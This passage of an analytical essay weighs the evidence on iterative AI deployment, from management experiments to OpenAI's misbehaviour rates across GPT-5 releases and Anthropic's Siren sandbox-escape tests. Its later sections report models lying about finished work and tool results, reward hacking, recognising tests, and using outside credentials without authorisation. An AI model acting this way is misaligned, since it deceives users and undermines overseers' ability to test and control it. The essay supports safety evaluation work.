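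Iteration mostly helped people who would otherwise have done badly. On the rugged landscape, 52% of sequential workers ended up near the worst of the three peaks, compared with 20% of iterative workers, but the shares who got near the best peak were similar, at 20% and 24%. Kagan and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the sum of the two scores or in the higher score. The advantage of iteration was also not statistically significant among people who happened to start with the easier part.

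For safety, the lower score often matters more, because an attacker can choose which safeguard to attack. A developer that spends six months perfecting its filter before starting on monitoring may run out of time for monitoring. The experiment supports alternating between the two.

This is much weaker evidence about how often to release. Both groups could try as many combinations as they had time for, and both saw each result immediately. They differed in how they divided their attention. Kagan and colleagues think switching gave people a fresh start, and in the task with ready-made words the iterative group did take words off the board more often, 3.5 times on average against 2.3. In the lemonade game, the iterative group also tried a wider range of settings. Some of its members were still exploring late in the game, when they would have gained more from refining what they had.

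In a variation more relevant to public releases, the researchers froze two of the four settings in each part halfway through the lemonade game, at the best values the player had found so far. People who worked iteratively under this rule did worse than both those who iterated freely and those who worked sequentially. A release can freeze parts of a configuration in a similar way. Once businesses have built products around how a model behaves, its developer will find it expensive to change that behavior, even if it arose more or less by accident in an early version.

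Early commitment may also explain a result that seems to conflict with the others. *Behavioral Aspects in Project Management* (Lieberum, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which agile working improved performance in a crossword-like design task but harmed it in a version of the lemonade game. Lieberum's explanation was that the time pressure of short work periods led people to explore too little and settle on a strategy too soon. Agile working produced acceptable solutions early, but it could reduce the best performances and favour small improvements over radical ones. A developer under pressure to ship a new version every few weeks might also explore too little and commit too soon.

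### Working in sprints

Agile teams often divide their work into *sprints*, short periods of fixed length that end on time even if the work is unfinished. In *Should We All Work in Sprints?*, Lieberum, Schiffels and Kolisch (2022) tested the effect of these deadlines on 342 people doing a deliberately dull task. Participants had 15 minutes to move sliders to given positions on five screens of 66 sliders each. The first slider on a screen earned 166 points and each later one earned less, down to 101 for the last. Since the screens were alike, the best plan was to spend three minutes on each.

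Some participants moved to the next screen automatically every three minutes. Others moved on when they chose and couldn't go back. In each group, some set themselves a goal before every screen except the first.

| Average points | No goals | Own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Moved on automatically | 19,961 | 20,315 |
| Moved on when they chose | 18,938 | 17,822 |

Deadlines raised the score by 5% among people without goals and by 14% among people with goals. People who could choose when to move on spent too long on the early screens and ran short of time for the later ones. Lieberum and colleagues named this mistake the "Progression Fallacy". Goals made it worse, because people set ambitious targets and stayed on a screen to reach them. With automatic deadlines, goals made no significant difference.

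The experiment doesn't show that iteration helps people learn, even though sprints are part of iterative development. Each participant did every screen once, in order, and nothing on one screen helped with the next. The experiment shows that deadlines can help people use their time better when they know that the returns are falling. A developer testing a model for dangerous behaviour doesn't know that, since another week of tests might find nothing or might find the worst fault of all. So even if sprints are a good way to organise the engineers' work, that is a poor reason to give a model to more people on a fixed date.

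### Teaching founders to test hypotheses

Founders of start-ups have more at stake than students protecting eggs. *A Scientific Approach to Decision-Making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Spina, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on whether a more rigorous way of learning from trials helps founders. The researchers followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. All the founders had ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether their idea was feasible. The researchers also taught one of the two groups to work out why their idea should succeed, predict what they would see if they were right, and test those predictions strictly. The other group followed its intuition.

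*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined this trial with three more, in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms in all. Founders who learned to test hypotheses were more likely to abandon their idea. They were also more likely to make one or two radical changes to what they offered or whom they offered it to, and less likely to make none or more than two. Their firms also performed better.

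Because both groups learned how to collect feedback, feedback alone can't explain the difference. The trained founders benefited more from it because they had decided beforehand how they would interpret it. Heron's developer could do the same by writing down, before each release, how often it expects each kind of fault and what result would make it withdraw the model. If it only reviews complaints afterwards, it can find a reason to continue in almost any set of results.

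Counting abandoned ideas as a success assumes that most of them were bad, but nobody can observe what they would have earned. Camuffo and colleagues argue that the training made founders more doubtful of their own ideas, which would lead them to drop some good ones too. A bias towards stopping is easier to defend for a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model than for a business, which would lose the earnings from those good ideas.

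### Companies with real customers

The best-known field study of iteration, Eisenhardt and Tabrizi's *Accelerating Adaptive Processes* (1995), examined the speed of 72 product development projects at computer companies in Asia, Europe and the United States. Projects with more design iterations, more testing, frequent milestones and a powerful leader finished sooner. Overlapping the phases and using computer-aided design were associated with faster work only in the more mature parts of the industry, and rewards for keeping to the schedule didn't help.

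This suggests that iteration is most useful when a team can't plan the whole product in advance, which is true of frontier models. But the companies chose their own methods, so well-run teams might have iterated more and also finished sooner, without iteration being the reason for their speed. Finishing sooner is also not a measure of quality, and it may be undesirable for a dangerous product.

MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti (2001) examined release more directly in *Developing Products on "Internet Time"*, a study of 29 internet software projects. Better products tended to come from teams that released an early version to customers and still had time to act on what they learned. Teams also tended to make better products if they had put more work into the product's architecture (how its parts fit together) or if their members had worked on more generations of products.

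Such early versions usually go to a limited group of customers, so this is evidence for combining iteration with staging. It also suggests that early feedback helps little if the design makes late changes difficult. A developer can replace a separate filter in days, but changing a behavior that is spread throughout the trained model may take another round of training. The study covered only 29 projects and had no random assignment, so it can't separate the effect of early release from the skill of teams that had a usable version early.

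UT Austin's *Giving Project Teams More Autonomy Boosts Productivity and Customer Satisfaction* describes a field experiment in which Indranil Bardhan and Narayan Ramasubbu compared agile and traditional teams at a large Indian software company over 50 months. They found no single best method, but performance improved when teams had more freedom to choose what suited their project. This finding is hard to apply to AI safety, because a team that can choose its own procedure can also skip an inconvenient test.

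#### Start-ups that adopt A/B testing

In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. The test itself is a proper experiment, but companies choose whether to start testing, so it is hard to measure how testing affects a company as a whole.

Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2022), in *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, followed about 35,000 technology start-ups and recorded when each adopted A/B testing software. A year after adoption, performance was 30% to 100% better, measured mainly by website visits. The start-ups also introduced more products and gave up sooner on ideas that did badly, which agrees with the trials by Camuffo and colleagues.

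Comparing each company with its own past controls for lasting differences between companies, such as a brilliant founder or a good location, but not for things that change at the same time as the software. For example, a start-up that has just raised money may hire engineers, buy testing tools and start advertising in the same month. The true effect could therefore be well below 30%, though it could still be worthwhile.

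Website visits are also a doubtful guide to safety, for the same reasons as engagement with Meta's chat characters.

#### Many small tests or a few large ones

A company with a limited number of users can test a few ideas on many users each, or many ideas on fewer users each. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) showed that the company should run many small tests if most gains come from rare, enormous successes, and a few large ones if most come from modest improvements.

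To see why, suppose Heron's developer has 10,000 users for tests. It can test one idea on all of them and measure the effect with a typical error of 1 point, or test a hundred ideas on a hundred users each, with a typical error of 10 points. It adopts an idea only if, given the result, the idea is more likely than not to help, and the effects of the ideas add together. The table shows the average total gain.

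| What the ideas are like | One large test | A hundred small tests |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter improve the score by 1; the rest worsen it by 1 | 0.12 | 0 |
| One in a hundred improves it by 100; the rest worsen it by 1 | 1 | 100 |

In the first case, a small test is so noisy that no plausible result would justify adopting an idea. In the second, the one great idea stands out even in a noisy test, and the most important thing is to have tested it.

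Azevedo and colleagues found that ideas at Microsoft's search engine Bing were more like the second case. About 2% of ideas produced roughly three quarters of the gains. They concluded that Bing could gain more by testing more ideas, each on fewer users.

For frontier AI, this finding supports trying many ideas in a sealed environment more than it supports trying them on the public through many small releases. With a frontier model, the rare and enormous results may be harms, and a developer that tries more ideas is more likely to hit on one. Small tests limit the damage from a bad search page because it bothers only the people who see it. They offer much less protection when a single user can cause the harm.

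### What iteration was worth at LinkedIn

Most field studies compare companies that iterate with companies that don't. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (Mao and Bojinov, 2021) instead presents a way to measure the value of iteration within one company, using tests the company has already run.

LinkedIn releases almost every new feature in stages. A feature might go first to 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of users, chosen at random, and then to 50%. If the results are good, everybody gets it. Engineers often fix problems between stages, so the last version tested can differ from the first. Mao and Bojinov measured the value of iterating as the improvement between these two versions.

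They compared the users of each version with users who still had the old product at the time. Comparing the two stages directly would have mixed the effect of the new version with ordinary week-to-week changes in users' behaviour. In this invented example, the score is the average number of pages a user views in a day.

| Stage | Old product | New feature | Effect of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
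| First test, original version | 5.00 | 5.02 | 0.02 |
| Last test, improved version | 5.10 | 5.16 | 0.06 |

The value of iteration is 0.06 − 0.02, or 0.04 pages. Comparing 5.16 directly with 5.02 would have given 0.14 and credited the engineers with a rise of 0.10 that happened to everyone. The method assumes that a given version would have had the same effect in either week. To keep experience with the original from distorting the result, it also compares people who first got the improved version in the last test with people who got the original in the first test.

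One of LinkedIn's real cases shows where the improvement can come from. A team released a new automatic ad-bidding system meant to help each campaign reach more people. In the first test, the main results improved, but campaigns with small target audiences spent less of their budgets. The engineers traced this to a single number that controlled bidding for all campaigns, and changed the system so that the number could vary by campaign. Later tests showed that this solved the problem.

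#### The 20% figure

Mao and Bojinov applied the method to 1,065 experiments that ended between January and July 2019, using a measure of people's activity on LinkedIn. They report in their abstract that iteration led to "an additional 20% improvement" in this measure, but this does not mean that people became 20% more active.

LinkedIn doesn't publish the raw numbers, so Mao and Bojinov expressed the gain as a share of the measure's rise since the same months of 2018. That share was 20.3%. If activity had grown by 5% in a year, for example, the gain would equal about 1% of activity. Their formula gives a weighted average over the experiments, not a total, so the 20.3% doesn't mean that iteration caused a fifth of LinkedIn's growth.

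The evidence for the gain is only suggestive, because a result at least this far from zero would turn up about 7% of the time even if iteration had no value. The monthly figures varied widely. June's was negative and July's was extremely high, partly because LinkedIn bans feature changes around its company holiday in early July, which pushed some improvements from one month into the next.

The pattern across features is more convincing. Features that started with 1% of users, usually because the engineers thought them risky or unfinished, tended to gain more from iteration than those that started with 25%, which gained almost nothing. We would expect this if the early tests were finding real problems, and it suggests that iteration helps most with the products a company understands least.

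The analysis also leaves out the losses LinkedIn avoided by dropping bad features early, because it includes only features that reached 50% of users. Mao and Bojinov describe how to measure these avoided losses. For a dangerous AI model, avoiding such losses could easily matter more than any improvement between versions.

#### No new risks between stages

According to Mao and Bojinov, LinkedIn's engineers may change a feature during its release only if the change is minor, meaning that it does not alter the feature's concept or introduce additional risks. The final version must also go through at least one test on 50% of users. If a change alters the essence of the product, the release starts again from the first small stage.

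Otherwise engineers could make a risky change after the 10% stage and release it straight to 50% of users without first testing it on a small group.

The 20% figure describes the value of small and apparently safe corrections. It doesn't cover bold changes made mid-release, because LinkedIn didn't allow them. The phased-release algorithm that Bojinov later helped design has a similar limit, since it fails when a new version's effect gets worse from stage to stage.

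A developer of AI models could adopt the same rule, but it would have trouble deciding which changes count as minor. Correcting a misspelt drug name in Heron's filter is surely minor. Retraining Heron on a few thousand corrected answers may look minor too, but it can alter replies on subjects that none of those answers mention. The engineer who changed LinkedIn's bidding number knew which part of the system it controlled, but nobody can be as confident about what a change to a model's weights will affect.

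### Conditions for carrying the findings over to frontier models

In the studies that favour iteration, outcomes are quick and measurable, losses are small and reversible, users don't affect one another, and successive versions are very similar. Frontier model releases sometimes meet some of these conditions.

Outcomes in these studies were quick and easy to measure. An egg breaks at once, and most LinkedIn experiments finish within a week. After a model release, the developer can measure common faults that show up in conversations, such as Heron's wrong doses, almost as quickly and easily. Harm that happens elsewhere or later is much harder to measure. If Heron helps write a convincing letter from a bank, the conversation looks the same whether a novelist sends the letter to an editor or a fraudster sends it to a thousand pensioners. For faults of this kind, the developer may release several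 more versions before it learns what the first one did, and by then it is no longer iterating in any useful sense.

*Small and reversible losses.* When LinkedIn's bidding system worked badly for small campaigns, the company lost some revenue and fixed the problem. Most errors by a chat model running on its developer's own servers are also small and reversible, although some, such as giving a wrong drug dose, are much worse than a bad advertisement. The condition fails if the developer has published the weights, or if the model can do serious damage before anyone reacts. A model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws doesn't meet it, even in a small release. LinkedIn also bears much of the loss from its own bad features, whereas much of the harm from a model can fall on outsiders.

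Mao and Bojinov's method assumes that users don't affect one another, and they leave social networks, where one user's version can affect another user, for future research. With AI models, an A/B test can miss harm completely when this assumption fails. Suppose that 1% of Heron's users get a new version, and a few of them use it to scam 10,000 of Heron's users at random. About 100 of the victims are in the trial group and 9,900 are in the comparison group. The two groups suffer at the same rate, so the test shows no harm, although the new version caused all of it. The assumption is reasonable when a model gives a wrong answer to the person who asked, but not for fraud, cyberattacks or propaganda, or when users teach each other how to get past a safeguard.

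Successive versions can stay alike when the change is a new filter or a tighter limit on access, but a new frontier model is rarely that similar to its predecessor, as OpenAI's stronger safeguards for Astra showed. Under LinkedIn's rule, such a model counts as a new product and has to start again with a small group, even if its predecessor did well with the whole public.

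## Misbehaviour rates in successive released models

If iterative deployment finds safer configurations, later released models should misbehave less often in real use than earlier ones. Developers rarely publish the figures needed to check this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, is an exception. It reports how often four successive models misbehaved in ChatGPT.

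### Four releases in the GPT-5 series

The four models were the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 over two weeks, and about 200,000 were with each of the other models over four weeks to three months.

GPT-5 judged the last reply in every conversation, using separate grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. These graders make mistakes, but the same graders judged all four models, so the differences in their misbehaviour rates don't come from OpenAI tightening or relaxing its standards between releases.

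The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes OpenAI staff, ChatGPT Enterprise, businesses that build their own products on the models, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. The figures therefore describe ordinary consumer chat and provide little evidence about settings where a model writes and runs code for hours.

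This table gives the rates in real use for nine kinds of content that OpenAI doesn't allow.

| Rule-breaking replies per 100,000 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
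| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Support for extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

From the first release to the last, six of the nine rates rose and three fell. The sum of all nine rose 41%, from 195 to 274 per 100,000, although a reply that broke two rules would count twice. Sexual content accounts for about half of the increase.

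Few of the rates moved steadily. Only the rates for help with non-violent crime and with self-harm fell at every release, and only the rate for graphic violence rose at every release. The rate for hate more than tripled with GPT-5.1, halved with GPT-5.2 and doubled again with GPT-5.4. The rates would have changed more steadily if the developer had learned from each release and kept what it had learned.

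Some of the smaller changes may be noise. In a sample of 200,000 replies, a true rate of 5 per 100,000 produces about ten cases, and chance often moves that number by three in either direction. The fall in self-harm could therefore be due to chance, but the rise in hate is much too large for that.

Williams and colleagues gave rates for eleven other kinds of behaviour, but only for the last two models. Most of these behaviours are *misaligned actions*, in which the model misleads the user or avoids the work, whatever the conversation is about.

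| Replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| States something its own reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have finished work it hasn't done | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Invents or misreports the results of a tool | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Claims experiences in the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |
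| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Encourages emotional dependence | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator and presents this as a search | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Says in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.2 |
| Reinforces delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 |

These rates are mixed too. GPT-5.4 asked for needless confirmation much less often, but it was three times as likely to lie about its tools.

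The browser trick, which OpenAI named *calculator hacking*, is a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model does something that looks like good work to whoever is scoring it. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it peaked and was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study. The rate fell sharply to 11.0 by GPT-5.2 but tripled with GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI already knew about the fault.

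### What else could explain the changes

These rates don't show that iteration makes models worse, partly because the users and their questions changed along with the models. GPT-5's sample runs from August to November, and GPT-5.4's covers two weeks in March. If more people asked for erotic stories in March, the rate of disallowed sexual content could rise even if the model refused the same requests as before.

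The rates also changed considerably while the model stayed the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each release with the changes between neighbouring releases, leaving out GPT-5.4 because its sample was too short. For the median category, rates varied more within one release than between releases, so a difference between two models is weak evidence about the models themselves. The difference between releases was larger only for the most changeable categories, roughly the top quarter. OpenAI kept changing the configuration between official releases, updating its system prompt (the standing instructions that a model gets before every conversation) and making other adjustments, which may account for some of the weekly movement.

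Besides lowering these nine rates, OpenAI had the aims any developer has of making its model more capable and having it refuse fewer harmless requests. A model that refuses less will usually break more content rules. Anthropic makes the same trade-off. It releases its largest model both as Claude Mythos, for approved users, and as Claude Fable, which has stricter filters for cybersecurity and biology. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early tests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new filters just as robust. If they are, the release was an improvement that a count of rule-breaking replies would not measure.

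Adding up replies also gives them equal weight, however serious they are. The three falling rates in the first table dropped by 41 in total, while the six rising ones rose by 120. Counting help with crime or self-harm as three times as bad as the average breach of the other rules would leave almost no overall change. A reader most concerned about sexual content involving minors would see a fivefold deterioration.

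The four releases show that iterative deployment doesn't reliably lower every misbehaviour rate. The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows whether another way of releasing would have done better. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5 in service until March, users might have found more ways around its rules. If it had instead spent those months on private tests and then made a single large release, the result could have been better or worse than GPT-5.4.

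### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues collected these rates mainly to check a method for predicting them, called *deployment simulation*. A developer has an unreleased model answer recorded conversations from an earlier release and counts how often it misbehaves. This matters when choosing how to release models, because a developer that can predict a fault before release doesn't need to expose the public to it to discover it.

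Suppose Heron 1 is in service and Heron 2 is ready. The developer picks 200,000 recorded conversations with Heron 1 at random and deletes the last reply from each. Heron 2 writes a new one, which no user ever sees. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the developer's list, and the developer adds any it finds. Graders then count the replies that show each kind. If 70 of the replies recommend a dangerous dose, the forecast for Heron 2 is 35 per 100,000. If the developer releases Heron 2, it runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the result with its forecast.

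In the notation of performative prediction, the simulation estimates R(a, b), the loss of a new model a on data that people produced with an old model b. Real use gives R(a, a). The two differ only insofar as users behave differently because of the new model. If Heron 2's stricter filter leads people to disguise their questions in new ways, recordings from Heron 1 will not contain those disguises.

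Some of OpenAI's other safety tests also start from real conversations, but from ones in which a model had already misbehaved. The researchers compared the simulation with these "Challenging Prompts", which OpenAI used in its published safety reports and launch decisions.

### How well the forecasts did

The simplest prediction is whether a rate will go up or down. Across the nine categories in the first table and three changes of model, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all the categories studied, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for about 84% of the larger changes.

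The gap between 92% and 54% depends partly on extremism. No model ever failed a Challenging Prompt on extremism, so that test always predicted no change, which accounted for three of its six errors. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation still did better, but ten cases is a small sample. The extremism errors are still a real failure of Challenging Prompts, because a test that every model passes can't show that a later model has become worse.

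Predicting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4.

| Replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
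| Help with violent crime | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Invents or misreports tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| States something it knows is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encourages emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted that the rate would triple in the released model, so a developer who saw it before release could have retrained the model first. But the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and a developer who relied on it would have thought the problem had almost disappeared.

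Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with the baseline prediction that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The researchers stress the first group because large changes matter most for a release. However, a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much, so it can't use the simulation only for those.

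The simulation estimated rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. By the researchers' statistical test, an average advantage that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. They do not treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected errors in the comparison figures after seeing the results. One figure for GPT-5.2 had been recorded as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was.

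OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The published analysis uses the April forecasts. Only the March forecasts would have been available when OpenAI decided to launch, and they didn't clearly beat either Challenging Prompts or the lazy prediction.

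#### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer recordings of its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as real use, but the rates often differed, and the worst errors came mainly from this mismatch. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the live service, and they have since changed this. Differences between GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations mattered less, and on their own would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5.

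This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users will ask. The result is less encouraging for bigger changes of model. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar enough that people used them in much the same way, but when a model gains a new ability, people bring it new kinds of tasks, and recordings of the old tasks won't show how it handles them. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such jumps.

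The simulation also helps separate changes in the models from changes in what users asked for. In the simulated conversations, the rate of hateful replies rose from 12.2 to 20.2 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, fell from 37.9 to 27.6 with GPT-5.2, and rose from 14.3 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4. These changes are smaller than those in real conversations but go in the same directions. So the models themselves probably became more, then less, then more willing to write hateful replies, and changes in users' requests added to the effect.

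#### What a simulation can replace

Before releasing a model, a developer can now learn much of what it would otherwise learn from a public release about common faults in ordinary chat. For example, the automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, though the researchers established this only after the release and only for this one, fairly frequent fault.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so a simulation misses rare faults for the same reason that a small trial does. An audit of the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, but even a sample of that size can only rule out new faults that occur in more than about one reply in 35,000.

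The method also depends on earlier releases, because it needs conversations that people have already had with a model. A company with no product, or an outside auditor, can use public recordings instead. Williams and colleagues tested this by replaying 100,000 chats from WildChat with each of three newer models. WildChat is a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, published with the users' consent. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the old chats, they correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a developer gains something from having its own users, but one that has never released anything can still get a good part of the benefit.

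A forecast and a small first stage work well together. At GPT-5.4's actual rate of calculator hacking, the first 100,000 replies would contain about 35 cases rather than the two forecast. The developer would learn from a very small release that its simulation was wrong, and could stop the rollout.

#### Models that use tools

Simulation is harder when a model takes actions as well as writing text. A coding task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, and each result affects what the model does next. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems would risk the accidents the developer wants to predict.

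Williams and colleagues instead used a second AI model to simulate the tools, working with about 120,000 recorded coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past results from the same tools, and read-only versions of network services. To test realism, they showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, about the rate expected from random guessing.

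The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories when staff used it for coding. OpenAI therefore had warning of a regression before anyone used the new model in daily work. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra, run through more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, got about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

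### Why tests and real use can disagree

Most published comparisons between versions come from tests that developers design to be difficult. A model can do better on these tests and still misbehave more often in use.

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 questions to Heron are trick questions and the rest are ordinary. The old version gives dangerous answers to 20% of the trick questions and 0.01% of the ordinary ones, or about 20 + 10 = 30 in total. After retraining, the new version gives dangerous answers to 10% of the trick questions but 0.03% of the ordinary ones, or about 10 + 30 = 40 in total. Heron's failure rate on a test made up entirely of trick questions has halved, but its users get a third more dangerous answers.

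Something like this may have happened with the GPT-5 series. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on the Challenging Prompts for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. The opposite happened with violent crime between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, where failures on the test rose from 1.8% to 4.1% while the rate in real use fell by almost half.

Difficult tests are still useful because they can reveal a severe fault that a random sample of conversations would almost never contain. They can also follow real use closely if the developer builds them from real failures. When OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running internal model into tests, improvement on those tests carried over to safer behaviour in use. But a score on difficult questions is misleading when a developer treats it as an estimate of how often users will meet a problem.

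#### Models that recognise a test

Misbehaviour rates in tests and in use can also differ because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, the tests will understate how often it misbehaves in use. OpenAI has acknowledged that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They showed it complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

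In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that it was being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The reasoning covered how somebody might check or score its work in 62% and 76% of those tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In deployment simulation, every measure of such awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use.

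The method's forecasts of particular rates vary in accuracy. Its clearest advantage is probably that a model that can't distinguish a simulation from its ordinary work has little opportunity to behave differently in the simulation.

### Sandbox tests of successive Claude models

Anthropic's results look far more like steady improvement than OpenAI's. The company put its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes and recorded whether they used credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

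Anthropic engineers O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe a test of this kind in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Each scenario gives the model a routine task and places something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the test has 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell or permit the model to leave the sandbox. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the faulty one so that nothing real is at risk.

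Siren measures three behaviours separately: trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. The rate of the last and most serious was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, so the large improvement was in what they did afterwards.

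Anthropic isn't sure why newer Claude models behave better. Training examples and exercises about respecting boundaries may have helped, 杨 reported. Alternatively, newer models may more often recognise that a carelessly built sandbox with a tempting file beside it is a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over these explanations between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

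Evaluation awareness has increased. Anthropic examined its models' internal workings during safety audits and counted the transcripts in which recognition of a test appeared to shape a choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites these figures and criticises the company for publishing them without estimating how much awareness changes behaviour, or even whether it makes the models behave better or worse.

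In Anthropic's figures, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were almost equally aware of being tested, at 35% and 36%, yet Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources in 12.7% of Siren scenarios and Opus 5.5 in no more than 1.6%. If awareness were the whole explanation, their misuse rates should be closer. The audits and Siren are different tests, so this is far from proof, but it suggests that training explains a good part of Opus 5.5's lower rate.

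Even a real improvement in Siren wouldn't show how often the models leave their sandboxes in ordinary use, and Anthropic warns against reading the rates that way. In its safety report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported finding one kind of misaligned action in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Siren measures a different behaviour and counts it in a different unit, but the gap between 12.7% and 0.01% gives an idea of how much a test can raise a rate by design. The Claude series has had setbacks too. In the same report, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

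#### Changing the surroundings instead of the model

The Siren scenarios ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. Anthropic then added three of them. It told the models what kind of sandbox they were in, what they weren't allowed to reach, and to stop and report if they lacked permission. This alone reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox, and automatically checked each command before it ran. With all three measures, the rate of misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

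So Mythos 5, the worst of these models on its own, behaved better with good safeguards than Mythos 5.2 did without them. Anthropic achieved this in private, without training a new model. The true benefit may be smaller, because Anthropic tuned the automatic check on Siren itself, and safeguards usually do best on the test used to tune them.

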